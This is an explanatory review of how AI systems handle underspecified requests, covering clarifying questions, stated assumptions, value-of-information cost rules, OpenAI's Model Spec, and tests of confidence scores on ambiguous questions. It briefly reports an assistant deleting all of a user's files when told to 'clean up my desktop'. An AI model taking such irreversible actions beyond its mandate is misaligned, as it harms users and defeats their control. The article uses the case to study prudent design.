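# Underspecified requests to AI systems: clarifying questions, acceptable ranges of output and calibrated confidence

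## Why one request can have several right answers

A request is underspecified when, even with its context, it leaves open something that affects which output would serve the user. People constantly make such requests of one another, and the listener can usually work out what is meant by knowing the speaker or asking. Chatbots, and software agents that search, buy or write code for people, receive the same sort of request but often have less information for interpreting it.

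Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use the request "Book a flight to London" to show how much an instruction can omit. It leaves out the traveller's preferences, such as budget, time of day and tolerance for layovers. It also leaves out requirements that hold whatever the traveller prefers, such as the date, whether a return flight is needed, and arrival before a meeting starts. The missing context includes the nearest airport, who is paying and, for a user in Toronto, whether London is the one in Ontario. Each way of filling in these details is an interpretation of the request. Dong and colleagues argue that no amount of model capability can resolve the ambiguity without external input. That is true if the system has only the words of the request, but a calendar or a record of past bookings is also external input, and a system that can read one may not need to ask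 the user.

### Three sources of variation

A language model can give different answers to the same request on different days without making a mistake. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a paper on measuring uncertainty in language models, separates three sources of this variation, each of which calls for a different next step.

Output variability means differences among outputs that are all correct or acceptable. The paper's example is a request for an animal that lives in the desert. Both a camel and a scorpion are acceptable, so the system should just answer. Input ambiguity is uncertainty about what the user means, which the user could resolve by replying. For example, "Which side won the war?" is ambiguous if nobody has mentioned a war yet, so the system should ask which war the user means. A knowledge gap exists when the question is clear but the system lacks the information to answer it.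 The system should then look up the answer or acknowledge that it doesn't have one.

These remedies are not interchangeable. A model can't find out which war a user meant by consulting an encyclopedia, and asking which desert animal a user wants doesn't help if any would do. The sources also overlap. A model asked for any desert animal may not know one, and it is hard to tell whether a model knows the answer to an ambiguous question until the meaning of the question is clear.

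Machine-learning researchers have usually divided uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and shrinks as knowledge grows, and aleatoric uncertainty, which belongs to the task and cannot be reduced. This division fits language badly. The choice between a camel and a scorpion is irreducible in a sense, but it is not noise, because both answers are good. The model could not have learned in training which of the two wars the user meant, but one short reply from the user settles it.

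*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) sorts questions by whether the wording makes clear what the user wants and whether anyone could list the valid answers, at least approximately.

| | Underspecified | Well specified |
|---|---|---|
| Finite answers | "Which continent is the most diverse?" The answer depends on what "diverse" measures. | "List the Nobel Prize winners from 2025." The answers come from a known, closed set. |
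| Unlimited answers | "Why do people lie?" Psychology, sociology and philosophy each offer a reading. | "Write a poem about AI." The request is clear and the possible poems have no end. |

A reply from the user helps mainly with the cases in the left-hand column, because those in the right-hand column still have several right answers after the user has explained everything.

The Nobel example is a little awkward because a request for the whole list has only one right answer, while a request for one name from it has several. *Why Don't You Know?* relies on this change of wording when it turns a question about both main factions in the English Civil War into a request to name one of them.

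The division between the table's left and right columns is also less firm than it looks. Kirsten and colleagues class "Recommend me a good book" as underspecified because it leaves out age, interests and language. The request omits nearly everything that matters if it comes from a parent choosing a present for a six-year-old, but it is complete if it comes from a reader who wants to be surprised. Whether a request is underspecified depends on which answers the user would mind getting, and the wording only partly reveals that.

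### How often requests leave something out

Kirsten and colleagues also looked at real questions, drawing 500 from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They used only English questions of 15 to 100 characters and had GPT-4o label them. It marked more than 75% as underspecified and 75% as having more than one valid answer. Both shares are probably higher than they would be for requests in general. Short questions omit more than long ones, and the labelling instructions counted a question as having several valid answers whenever different people could answer it differently, which includes questions people merely disagree about.

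A far larger study, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026), counted friction rather than omissions. It defined friction as any event that impedes or slows the user's progress, and found it in 49.7% of 249,834 conversations sampled at random from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, between 25 April and 9 May 2026. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the Stanford group designed the study and interpreted the totals, while Anthropic ran the data collection.

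Underspecified requests played a part in about 61% of the conversations with friction, or roughly 30% of all conversations. An underspecified request was the source in 18.8% of the conversations with friction, and in a further 42.0% the source was an underspecified request combined with a misreading by the model. Capability limits accounted for 28.5% of the friction and hallucination for 8.3%.

The same study suggests that people write requests loosely. On a scale from 1 (vague goals) to 6 (precise language with explicit criteria), the most common score was 2 and the mean was 2.74. Users were more specific when more was at stake, but only about a fifth more specific on the most serious tasks than on throwaway ones.

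The 30% leaves out underspecified requests where the AI silently guessed right, or guessed wrong without the user noticing, because neither causes friction. The labels are also less reliable than the sample size suggests. A language model assigned them, following instructions that the researchers had refined on ten WildChat conversations per label until the model's labels matched their own. For privacy reasons, nobody could check the labels against the Claude conversations. The sample also excludes Anthropic's agent products, where a misreading can continue for many steps before anyone sees it. Still, the figure is the best available rough measure of how often vagueness visibly causes problems in ordinary chat.

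### Four ways to respond

A system that notices a gap in a request can respond in four ways. It can ask a clarifying question to find out which interpretation the user means. It can adopt one interpretation and tell the user so (a stated assumption), which leaves the user free to correct it. It can cover several interpretations in one reply, for instance by naming both the continent with the most languages and the one with the most species. Or it can choose one interpretation without telling the user. Developers, including OpenAI, have begun to write down when they want each response.

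*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) cites AQuA, a system for ambiguous questions about images that chooses whether to infer the likely meaning, list the possible meanings or ask the user to clarify.

Silently choosing an interpretation is a problem when the choice matters, because the user may never learn that a choice was made. But competent assistants do it routinely, and it is harmless when one output would satisfy every plausible interpretation. Each interpretation has an acceptable set, which is all the outputs that would be good enough under it. If these sets share at least one output, the system can produce that output without asking a question. For example, if a traveller didn't mention layovers or time of day and there is a cheap direct flight at noon, few people would object to that flight. If the sets do not overlap, as with the two Londons, any single booking is wrong under at least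 one interpretation.

People seem to follow this pattern. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 125 participants scenes such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. The bartender could list everything, list only one category, or ask what the customer was after. When the customer's taste was uncertain and the bar had few drinks, participants leaned more towards listing them all, since the full list suits every customer and is quick to give. When there were more drinks, uncertainty made participants more likely to ask.

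### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose a request has interpretations i, each with probability p_i, and write L(a, i) for the loss to the user when the system produces output a and the user meant i. A system that acts at once does best with the output whose average loss is smallest:

loss when acting now = min over a of Σ p_i L(a, i)

A system that first learns which interpretation is right can pick the best output for that one. Before the reply arrives, its expected loss is

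loss after a reply = Σ p_i min over a of L(a, i)

The value of a clarifying question is the expected loss from acting without the user's reply minus the expected loss from acting with it. The standard rule is to ask when that value exceeds the burden of asking.

Suppose a request has two possible readings. Acting on the wrong one wastes 10 minutes of the user's time, acting on the right one wastes none, and answering a clarifying question takes 2 minutes. If the likelier reading has probability 0.7, acting on it wastes 0.3 × 10 = 3 minutes on average. Asking would save those 3 minutes and take only 2, so the system should ask. If the likelier reading has probability 0.9, asking would save only 0.1 × 10 = 1 minute on average, so the system should go ahead without asking. At a probability of 0.8, asking saves as much time as it takes.

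That threshold applies only to these numbers. If a wrong guess wastes an hour, asking saves 6 minutes on average even at 0.9, and the system should keep asking until the likelier reading reaches about 0.97. Dong and colleagues mainly criticize systems that ask whenever confidence drops below a fixed level because the right level depends on the stakes. They had a language model estimate the probabilities and compute the value of each candidate question, on tasks from guessing an animal to diagnosing a disease. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

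The rule treats a reply that covers both readings as another possible output. If the likelier reading has a probability of 0.7 and this reply takes one extra minute to read, it loses 1 minute whichever reading is right. A question would then save only 1 minute, which is less than the time it takes. Stating an assumption reduces the loss from a wrong guess. If the user sees the assumption at once and can correct it in 4 minutes instead of 10, the expected loss is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 minutes, which is also less than the time a question takes.

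*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in an experiment on ambiguous questions, in which a language model played the user and answered the system's questions. When this simulated user could correct an answer afterwards, the paper's system asked fewer questions, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. Every other method in the comparison asked more. Real users may be less diligent than simulated ones about correcting a wrong answer, and if nobody reads an assumption the system states, the effect is the same as if the system had not stated it.

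By the same rule, a question can be unnecessary when one output is good enough under every plausible interpretation. Let "good enough" mean a loss of at most t minutes. Acting on that output then loses at most t minutes on average, so asking first can't save more than that. If the question itself takes at least t minutes, asking saves no time overall. However, even an unlikely interpretation can justify a question if missing it would do enough damage. Suppose an interpretation has a one in a hundred chance of being right, and acting on the wrong one would delete two days' work, or about 1,000 minutes. That adds 10 minutes of expected loss, which is enough by itself to justify a 2-minute question.

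Ignoring the drawbacks of asking, such as delay, a clarifying question never has negative expected value. Whatever output the system would choose without asking, its loss under each interpretation is at least as large as that of the best output for that interpretation, so the same is true on average across interpretations. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove a version of this for their own system, provided that asking changes only the system's information. That condition fails if, for example, a fare rises while the traveller considers the question, and the loss from the delay must then be subtracted from the question's value.

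These ideas come from older work in decision theory. Dong and colleagues credit the concept of the value of information to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's 1961 work and Ronald Howard's 1966 work. In computing, *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) starts from Eric Horvitz's principles for interfaces, which include using dialogue to resolve key uncertainties while considering the burden of that dialogue.

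Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, applied a closely related measure, the expected value of perfect information, to clarifying questions. They collected about 77,000 posts from technical help forums, each with a reader's question and the answer to it, and trained a neural network to rank candidate questions. To score a question, they multiplied the probability of each possible answer by the usefulness of the post with that answer added, then summed the results. For someone struggling with settings on Ubuntu, an operating system, "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question. Asking for the make of the wifi card is a poor one because the answer is unlikely to help. Asking whether the person has one exact version is also poor because a "no" tells the helper little.

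Their score ranks questions but cannot determine whether to ask one at all, because it does not subtract what the helper could achieve without asking or the effort of answering. The formula that Dong and colleagues use subtracts both. It also drops the assumption that one reply reveals the whole interpretation. Instead, the system works out the best action after each possible reply and averages the results. A known weakness of looking only one question ahead is that the system will ask neither of two questions that are worth asking together but not alone.

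There can also be several good clarifying questions for the same request. Rao and Daumé had pairs of experts choose the best question for a post from ten candidates, and agreement was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Yet for about 85% of the posts, both experts accepted more than two of the ten questions as valid.

A question is worth asking only if the reply could change what the system does. *Proactive Service Agents* states formally that a question has no positive information value if no answer would alter the system's beliefs, its authorization or the value of its actions. Reducing uncertainty is not enough to justify a question. If the only fare within budget assigns seats at random, the system has no reason to ask whether the traveller prefers an aisle seat, even if it is entirely unsure. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared their system with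 two that asked questions to reduce uncertainty. Those two gave about equally correct answers but, with the model GPT-5.4-mini, needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

### Calibrated confidence

The rule is only as reliable as the probabilities it uses. A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives 80% confidence to each of 50 answers, about 40 should be right. If only 30 are right, the system is overconfident at that level.

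In the two-reading example, a system that assigns a probability of 0.9 to a reading that is right only 70% of the time calculates that a question would save 1 minute on average, so it does not ask. Its users lose an average of 3 minutes, when a question would have taken 2. An underconfident system, which assigns 0.7 to a reading that is right 90% of the time, asks a question that takes 2 minutes and saves an average of 1.

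Calibration alone does not make confidence useful. Suppose half of all requests have a reading that is right 90% of the time, and the other half have two equally likely readings. A system that reports 70% confidence on every request is perfectly calibrated, but under the rule it always asks, which takes 2 minutes per request. A system that can distinguish the two halves asks only about the second half, which lowers the average to 1.5 minutes.

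Requests with several right answers also make it unclear what a model's confidence refers to. Suppose a model asked for a desert animal would name the camel 40% of the time, the scorpion 35% and the fennec fox 25%. The probability that it says "camel" is 40%, but the probability that "camel" is a right answer is close to 100%. A user deciding whether to trust the answer needs the second number. Many common confidence scores measure something closer to the first, so they do worse on such questions.

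## OpenAI's written rule for asking, assuming and answering

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The version that OpenAI (2025) issued on 27 October 2025 includes a guideline headed "Consider uncertainty, state assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". This guideline is close to a verbal statement of the cost rule.

OpenAI has revised the Spec three times since then. The latest revision, on 29 October 2026, reorganised it around five values, with faithfulness to human intent first. The worked examples below come from the October 2025 version. The 2026 changes most relevant here concern ambiguity, memory and side effects. In both versions, OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

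### The default and its exceptions

Under the guideline, the model should weigh the downsides of a wrong assumption against those of asking the user for more information. It should usually attempt the task and then name the information that would help it do better. Someone who asks for a training plan for a 10-kilometre run would get a plan and a note that knowing their current weekly distance would help improve it.

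This default suits chat because a model can write a draft in seconds and the user can throw it away. The draft may be good enough. If it isn't, it can still help a user who couldn't have described the right tone in advance but recognises the wrong one when they see it.

The default is also easy to override. OpenAI ranks instructions in five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Guidelines have the least authority, and a user can override one implicitly, through context or past behaviour. For example, OpenAI says that asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. By the same logic, a user who has dismissed three clarifying questions has probably overridden the guideline on asking them.

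OpenAI writes such defaults because requests leave so much unspecified. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not say whether they want an explanation or just something that runs. OpenAI accepts that a model could in theory work this out from broader principles, but considers it impractical to do so on the fly and thinks it would make the model's behaviour less predictable.

An assistant needs stronger grounds to act without asking when a step can't be undone or when the request doesn't imply it. OpenAI describes a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. The assistant could have prevented this by asking, or by moving everything into one folder, which would tidy the screen and take a few seconds to reverse if the user wanted something else. In September 2025, OpenAI added principles, listed in its *Model Release Notes*, that the model should prefer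 reversible methods, minimise disruption and disclose any irreversible action.

A model may lack permission to take steps that the request doesn't imply, even when it is nearly sure the user would like them. The same notes compare the assistant to a consultant working under an agreed scope of work. The assistant needs the user's explicit or implicit agreement on permitted actions, subgoals and costs. Suppose an agent is told to find a flight and is 95% sure that the user would want the one it found. If the fare is rising, a calculation of expected loss alone could favour booking at once. Under the consultant principle, the agent should still ask, because the user agreed only to a search. The reply would settle whether the agent may book, though it would hardly change the agent's estimate of what the user wants.

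### Four worked examples

If a user requests a Valentine's card without saying who it is for or whether it should be funny, OpenAI wants the model to ask for these details before writing. Few cards suit both a spouse of thirty years and someone the user met last month.

The cost rule supports this verdict only under certain conditions. Suppose that describing the recipient takes 2 minutes and reading a card takes 15 seconds. Asking first then takes 2.25 minutes in all. Drafting first takes 0.25 minutes if a generic card will do, and 0.25 + 2.25 minutes if it won't. With q for the chance that a generic card will do, drafting first is quicker when

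0.25 + (1 − q) × 2.25 < 2.25, which means q > 1/9.

So asking first is right if fewer than one user in nine would accept a generic card. That is believable for a card to a partner, but less so for a user who just wants a verse to copy out. The threshold rises with the time it takes to read the draft. It is one in three for a draft that takes a minute to read, and would be higher still for a long report. A Valentine's card is a rather weak example of a request that needs a question first, because it is so short.

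When a user asks about colleges in Rochester, OpenAI wants the model to assume a city and state that assumption. Rochester, New York, is the larger city and has the better-known universities, but Rochester, Minnesota, has colleges too. Suppose a user who meant the other city needs 30 seconds to notice and correct the assumption, while answering a clarifying question first would take every user 10 seconds. Asking then saves time only if the chance of a wrong guess is above one third. If 90% of users mean New York, assuming it loses an average of 3 seconds per user, compared with 10 for asking. Assuming a city remains the better choice over a wide range of numbers.

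Stating the assumption helps little in this example, because the names of the colleges already show which city is meant. It would help much more if the user had asked about the average rent in Rochester, because a figure for the wrong city would look just as plausible and the user might never find out.

The third example is a question about the Giants' roster. New York has a football team of that name and San Francisco a baseball team, and neither reading is likely enough for the model to assume it safely. OpenAI accepts several responses: the model can ask which team the user means, answer for both, or use what it remembers about the user. The best choice depends partly on the length of the answer. If the user wants to know how many players are on the roster, two numbers cover both readings and a question would be a nuisance. If the user wants all the names, answering for both teams would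 mean listing about 80, most of them useless, so a short question seems better.

Information from earlier conversations can make both asking and assuming unnecessary. For example, a user who discussed their baseball season tickets last week probably means the San Francisco team. OpenAI expanded its guidance on this in October 2026. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) described the addition as a separate section on memories, earlier conversations and context from tools. The commentator Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). According to his summary, the model should adapt to the information it has about the user without overgeneralising from it, overriding details of the request or revealing private information. Where possible, it should use the information silently or naturally.

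The advice to do this silently is hard to reconcile with the Rochester example, where the model states its guess. If a model uses memory to choose the baseball team and doesn't mention it, the user can't tell whether it considered the other team. The omission is harmless with a roster, because a football fan will notice a list of pitchers, but it is riskier when the user can't see the error in the answer, as with the average rent.

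A request that seems complete to the user can also be underspecified for the model, because the model may no longer have access to everything the user has said. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT may cut the history of a very long conversation, and that the user may not know which parts remain. When a message could be either a follow-up or a change of subject, the model should lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant, while considering cues such as the time between messages.

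In the last example, a developer has set the model to translate code, and the model should not ask about an ambiguity. OpenAI points out that some developers feed the output straight into an application, which typically needs a precise format, and that the model cannot determine whether there is an end user at all. If the model replied with a clarifying question, the application could receive it in place of a program, and there might be nobody to answer it. The whole task would then fail, whereas in chat the question would take two minutes of someone's time. The model can still state an assumption in a code comment, which a person can read and which does not affect how the program runs.

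### How the wording changed

The first version of the Spec, from May 2024, had the heading "Ask clarifying questions when necessary", which Mowshowitz discussed at the time in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. It also had an "interactive" setting, on by default, that made the model chatty and had it ask clarifying questions. A developer whose software processed the output could turn this setting off, but had to remember to do so.

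By February 2025, according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the heading was "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", and the rule had the weak authority of a guideline. The new heading put assumptions before questions and replaced "necessary" with "appropriate", a looser standard because a question can be appropriate even when the model could manage without it. By October 2025 OpenAI had added "Consider uncertainty" to the start of the heading, and the "interactive" switch no longer appeared among the settings. The model now had to judge from context whether a question made sense.

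The changes follow the order in which a careful assistant would reason, because it needs some idea of how unsure it is before it can choose between assuming and asking. The heading still doesn't specify how unsure the assistant must be before it should ask rather than assume.

The October 2026 revision covers how to interpret requests in more detail. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz reports that the revision discusses at length how to follow both the letter and the spirit of instructions. The model should cover all readings of an ambiguous question if it can. It should ask for clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative, and check with users when it expects that they might not endorse their own request on reflection.

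In OpenAI's example of that last case, a user wants to send an angry email and might later regret it. This differs from ordinary ambiguity because the request is clear, but the user may not still want it tomorrow. OpenAI lets the model mention the possible regret but warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A prediction of what the user would choose after thinking it over does not count as the user's choice. A system that only minimised expected loss could miss this distinction, because it would treat the possible regret as one more interpretation of the request and might act on it without telling the user.

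Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that, under the revision, users can ask for an answer from a particular perspective, but the model should not infer such a wish from what it thinks they want to hear. So on a contested political question, the model should stay objective even if memory makes it fairly confident which side the user is on.

Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI moved the principle on controlling side effects from root level, which nobody can override, to user level, so a user can now explicitly tell an agent to stop worrying about disruption. He regrets the change, although an AI model he consulted gave the answer that it made no practical difference. But OpenAI also added a root-level rule that the model should treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. The rule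 sets the model's assumption in advance because mistaking reality for a test could do lasting damage, while the opposite mistake only loses a little efficiency.

### Anthropic and Microsoft

Anthropic addresses the same questions in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The company asks Claude to read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, to consider the goals behind them and the standards the user hasn't spelled out, and to ask when there is real ambiguity. For example, an assistant reads a request too liberally if it rewrites an essay's argument when the user wanted the spelling fixed, and too literally if it fixes a misspelt name in one paragraph but leaves it wrong in the next.

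For long tasks that Claude carries out on its own, Anthropic's advice is closer to weighing the benefit of a pause against the time lost. Waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, so Claude should look for ways round the delay, such as asking a question while it continues other work, or making a choice that is clear and easy to reverse. A pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. OpenAI's rules on side effects lead to much the same behaviour.

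OpenAI and Anthropic differ more in method. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October 2026 revision increased the difference. The two companies differ little on clarifying questions, because OpenAI's guideline also relies on judgement. The clearest difference is that OpenAI works through specific examples, such as Rochester and the Giants, which critics can dispute.

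*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) mentions that Microsoft published its own draft rulebook in September 2026. The draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around a rule. These provisions settle conflicts between a task and a rule, and they affect unclear requests only indirectly, by making it more acceptable to leave a task unfinished than to do one without authorisation.

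### Who pays for a wrong assumption

Answering first by default can save time on average and still treat some users badly. Suppose 90% of the people who ask for a dinner recipe eat meat, a wrong guess wastes 10 minutes, and a question takes 2. Assuming that everyone eats meat then wastes less time on average than asking. But only the vegetarians lose that time, and if the system has no memory, they lose it every time they ask.

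Park, Donahue and Raghavan address this problem in *When to Ask a Question* (2026), a theoretical paper for FORC, a conference on responsible computing. In their model, users choose how much to tell a system about their preferences, and the system infers the rest from what it knows about users in general. Preferences are often correlated, so one answer can also reveal preferences the system didn't ask about. They work out how much the system should ask before generating anything, balancing the burden of its questions against how well the output represents what the user wants. Their main conclusion is that inference favours people with typical preferences and that asking can offset this bias without an excessive number of questions.

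This gives OpenAI's default only partial support. Correlated preferences make it possible to ask less, and a good first question can replace several later ones. But the result counts against a rule of assuming the most common reading whenever that causes the least trouble on average. The analysis concerns questions asked before the output, so it doesn't settle whether a draft with a stated assumption would protect the same users. In the recipe example, such a draft probably would protect the vegetarian if they could correct it in a few seconds. It would help less if the meat were one ingredient in a week of meal plans and shopping lists.

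### Is the rule itself underspecified?

An obvious objection to OpenAI's guideline is that it is underspecified, like the requests it is meant to handle. It leaves open when a question is "appropriate" and how serious the consequences have to be before the model should stop and ask. In the Valentine's example, switching from one set of plausible numbers to another changes whether the model should ask or write the card.

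Broader research on specifications gives the objection some support. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 scenarios that required a model to trade off two legitimate values. They tested twelve leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on these scenarios and scored how strongly each response favoured either value. The models diverged significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios.

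The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own Spec. Scenarios in which all five broke the Spec were 5 to 13 times as common where the models disagreed most as elsewhere. Disagreement among models was therefore a useful sign of problems in the Spec's text, such as principles that contradict each other or that readers can interpret in several ways. The three language models that judged compliance agreed only moderately with one another (a kappa of 0.42), so it was often unclear what the Spec required.

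These figures don't measure how often the guideline on clarifying questions fails. The study used scenarios built to force hard choices between values, so conflict is far more common in them than in ordinary use, and most had nothing to do with unclear requests. The study also predates the 2026 revisions. But the same mechanism applies to the guideline. When a text leaves a trade-off open, different models resolve it in different ways.

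Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about the October 2026 version. He argues that several considerations already support the answers to many of its new examples, so the examples don't show the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases. The Rochester example is open to the same criticism, since almost any reasonable estimate of the downsides gives the same result. A more instructive example would be close to the threshold and include an explanation of which fact would change the answer.

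Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers have little independent guidance on writing model specifications. They also list eight open problems in specifying safe and desirable behaviour.

OpenAI replies in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that guidelines are meant to leave room for judgement. This is a fair answer for much of what the guideline covers. If one model asks which Giants the user means and another answers for both teams, both have followed the rule, and the difference should not be counted as a failure. A rule exact enough to remove the difference would have to fix in advance how much of a burden a question is, and that burden differs between a person chatting on a phone and a program translating code at night.

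The reply is weaker where a wrong guess could do serious harm. OpenAI justifies its written defaults partly by their predictability, and a user who gives an agent access to their files needs to know in advance whether it will ask before deleting them. A rule that leaves room for judgement is least useful to that user. OpenAI's separate rules on scope and side effects make the agent's behaviour somewhat more predictable, although since October 2026 a user can waive the rule on side effects.

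In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe presented a set of tests of how well the models follow the Spec, in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. They described the Spec as a living document that OpenAI extends as it finds new cases that need a rule. When a guideline permits several responses to the same request, a test can't compare the model's reply with a single correct one. It has to accept every response the guideline allows and still catch a model that guesses when it should have asked.

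## Testing confidence scores on questions with several right answers

Researchers have built many confidence scores for language models but have tested them mostly on trivia questions with one right answer, where the only reason for doubt is that the model may not know the answer. *Why Don't You Know?* tested how well 16 scores work when a question has several right answers or an unclear meaning.

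In 2020, Min and colleagues published AmbigQA, a set of real search queries with several plausible answers for the unclear ones, and found that more than half of the queries were ambiguous. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) discusses one of these queries: "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" The answer could be an anagram or dyslexia. But AmbigQA does not separate the causes of uncertainty, so a confidence score could do badly on it for more than one reason.

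### One question in three versions

*Why Don't You Know?* starts from *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2025), a dataset of questions with several right answers. GPT-5 wrote three versions of each question, and graduate students accepted, edited or rejected them. This left 539 matched triplets, or 1,617 questions.

For example, one version might ask which football club was the first to win all three of the European Cup, the Cup Winners' Cup and the UEFA Cup, to which the only right answer is Juventus. A version with several right answers would ask for any club that has won all three, such as Juventus, Ajax or Bayern Munich. An unclear version would refer to "those tournaments" without naming them, so the model should ask which tournaments the user means. Because the three versions share a subject and call for equally short answers, any difference in how well a confidence score performs is likely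 to come from the type of question.

The unclear versions were the hardest to write. GPT-5 tended to remove so much that only "Who said that?" remained, or to leave enough detail to identify the answer. The students edited 218 of its 592 attempts and rejected 26. They also checked that no interpretation was meaningfully more likely than the others. This makes the experiment cleaner, but it excludes requests like the one about colleges in Rochester, where one reading is likely enough to assume.

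The researchers put the questions to three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B), the larger Llama 3.3 70B, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. GPT-5 marked the replies, and on a sample of 450 it agreed with a human marker at least 98% of the time for each type of question.

A reply to an unclear question counted as right only if the model asked for more information, pointed out the ambiguity or declined to answer. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 3.5% of cases and Qwen in 0.7%, and the other three models never did. But the prompt's instruction to give only a short answer in one sentence discourages questions, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary chat. The marking scheme also counted a reply that both answered and asked for clarification as a plain guess, although some replies of this kind would be acceptable under OpenAI's guideline.

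### How the scores work

The 16 scores belong to four families. Token-probability scores use the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of one) as it writes. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. The simplest score, sequence probability, is the negative logarithm of that number, so an answer with a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69 and one with a probability of 0.1 scores 2.30. Higher scores mean more uncertainty. A variant divides the score by the number of tokens, so that an answer doesn't look uncertain just because it is long.

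Consistency scores require the model to answer the same question several times. One counts the different meanings among the answers. Another, called the degree matrix, averages how similar each answer is to all the others. Both rely on the assumption that a model that can answer correctly will give the same answer each time.

Hybrid scores combine the probabilities of a model's answers with their meanings. Semantic entropy groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", and measures how evenly the probability is spread across the groups. Semantic density measures how much of the probability belongs to answers close in meaning to the model's main answer.

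For verbalised confidence, the researchers show the model its own answer and ask for the probability that it is correct.

The researchers compared the scores mainly by their prediction rejection ratio (PRR). Suppose a system withholds its most uncertain answers first. If the score is any good, most of the withheld answers are wrong and accuracy among the rest goes up. The ratio compares this improvement with what a perfect ordering would achieve:

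PRR = (A_score − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random)

Here A is the average accuracy of the remaining answers as the system withholds more and more of them, up to 75%. A PRR of 1 means the ordering is perfect, 0 means it is no better than chance, and a negative value means it is worse.

Suppose a system gives four answers, one of them wrong, and its accuracy is measured on the answers that remain after it withholds none, one, two and three. Withholding answers in random order keeps accuracy at 75% on average. A perfect ordering withholds the wrong answer first, which gives 75%, 100%, 100% and 100%, an average of 93.75%. A confidence score that causes the wrong answer to be withheld second gives 75%, 67%, 100% and 100%, an average of about 85.4%. Its PRR is (85.4 − 75) / (93.75 − 75), or about 0.56.

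The PRR depends only on how a confidence score ranks the answers. A badly calibrated score can therefore have a high PRR, for instance if it is 99% for answers that are nearly always right and 98% for answers that are usually wrong.

### Every score got worse

Averaged over the five models, each of the 16 scores did best on questions with one right answer. The table shows the PRR for five of these scores.

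| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with unclear questions | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Degree matrix | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 | 0.336 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

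Semantic density was the best of the 16 confidence scores on questions with one right answer, but its result fell from 0.644 to 0.392 on questions with several. Verbalised confidence fell furthest, from 0.611 to 0.262. On the mixture of all three question types, which is closest to what a deployed system receives, the best result was only 0.426.

Questions with several right answers degraded confidence scores more for larger models. For Llama 3.3 70B, verbalised confidence fell from 0.764 to 0.076, which is close to useless. Of the 16 scores, 7 improved slightly for Qwen and 4 for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers suggest that a small model may have learned only one of the right answers and keep repeating it, while a larger model has learned several and spreads its probability among them, which can make it look less sure.

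The PRRs for GPT-4.1, the strongest model, are less certain than their three decimal places suggest. It gave wrong answers to only 28 of the questions with one right answer and 44 of those with several, so a handful of answers could change its PRR noticeably. But all 16 of its scores fell, so chance probably doesn't explain the overall pattern.

The researchers also tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 with the five scores that need only the text of the answers. All five did worse on questions with several right answers. Verbalised confidence, which comes from asking the model how sure it is, fell least when the three types were mixed, from 0.625 to 0.542 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.478 to 0.422 for GPT-5.6. For these newer models, it worked better on the mixture than comparing repeated answers.

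### Two errors in opposite directions

Several right answers make a model look less certain than it should. Entropy shows this clearly. If a model gives each possible answer i a probability p_i, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

and the result is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A model that always gives the same answer has an entropy of zero.

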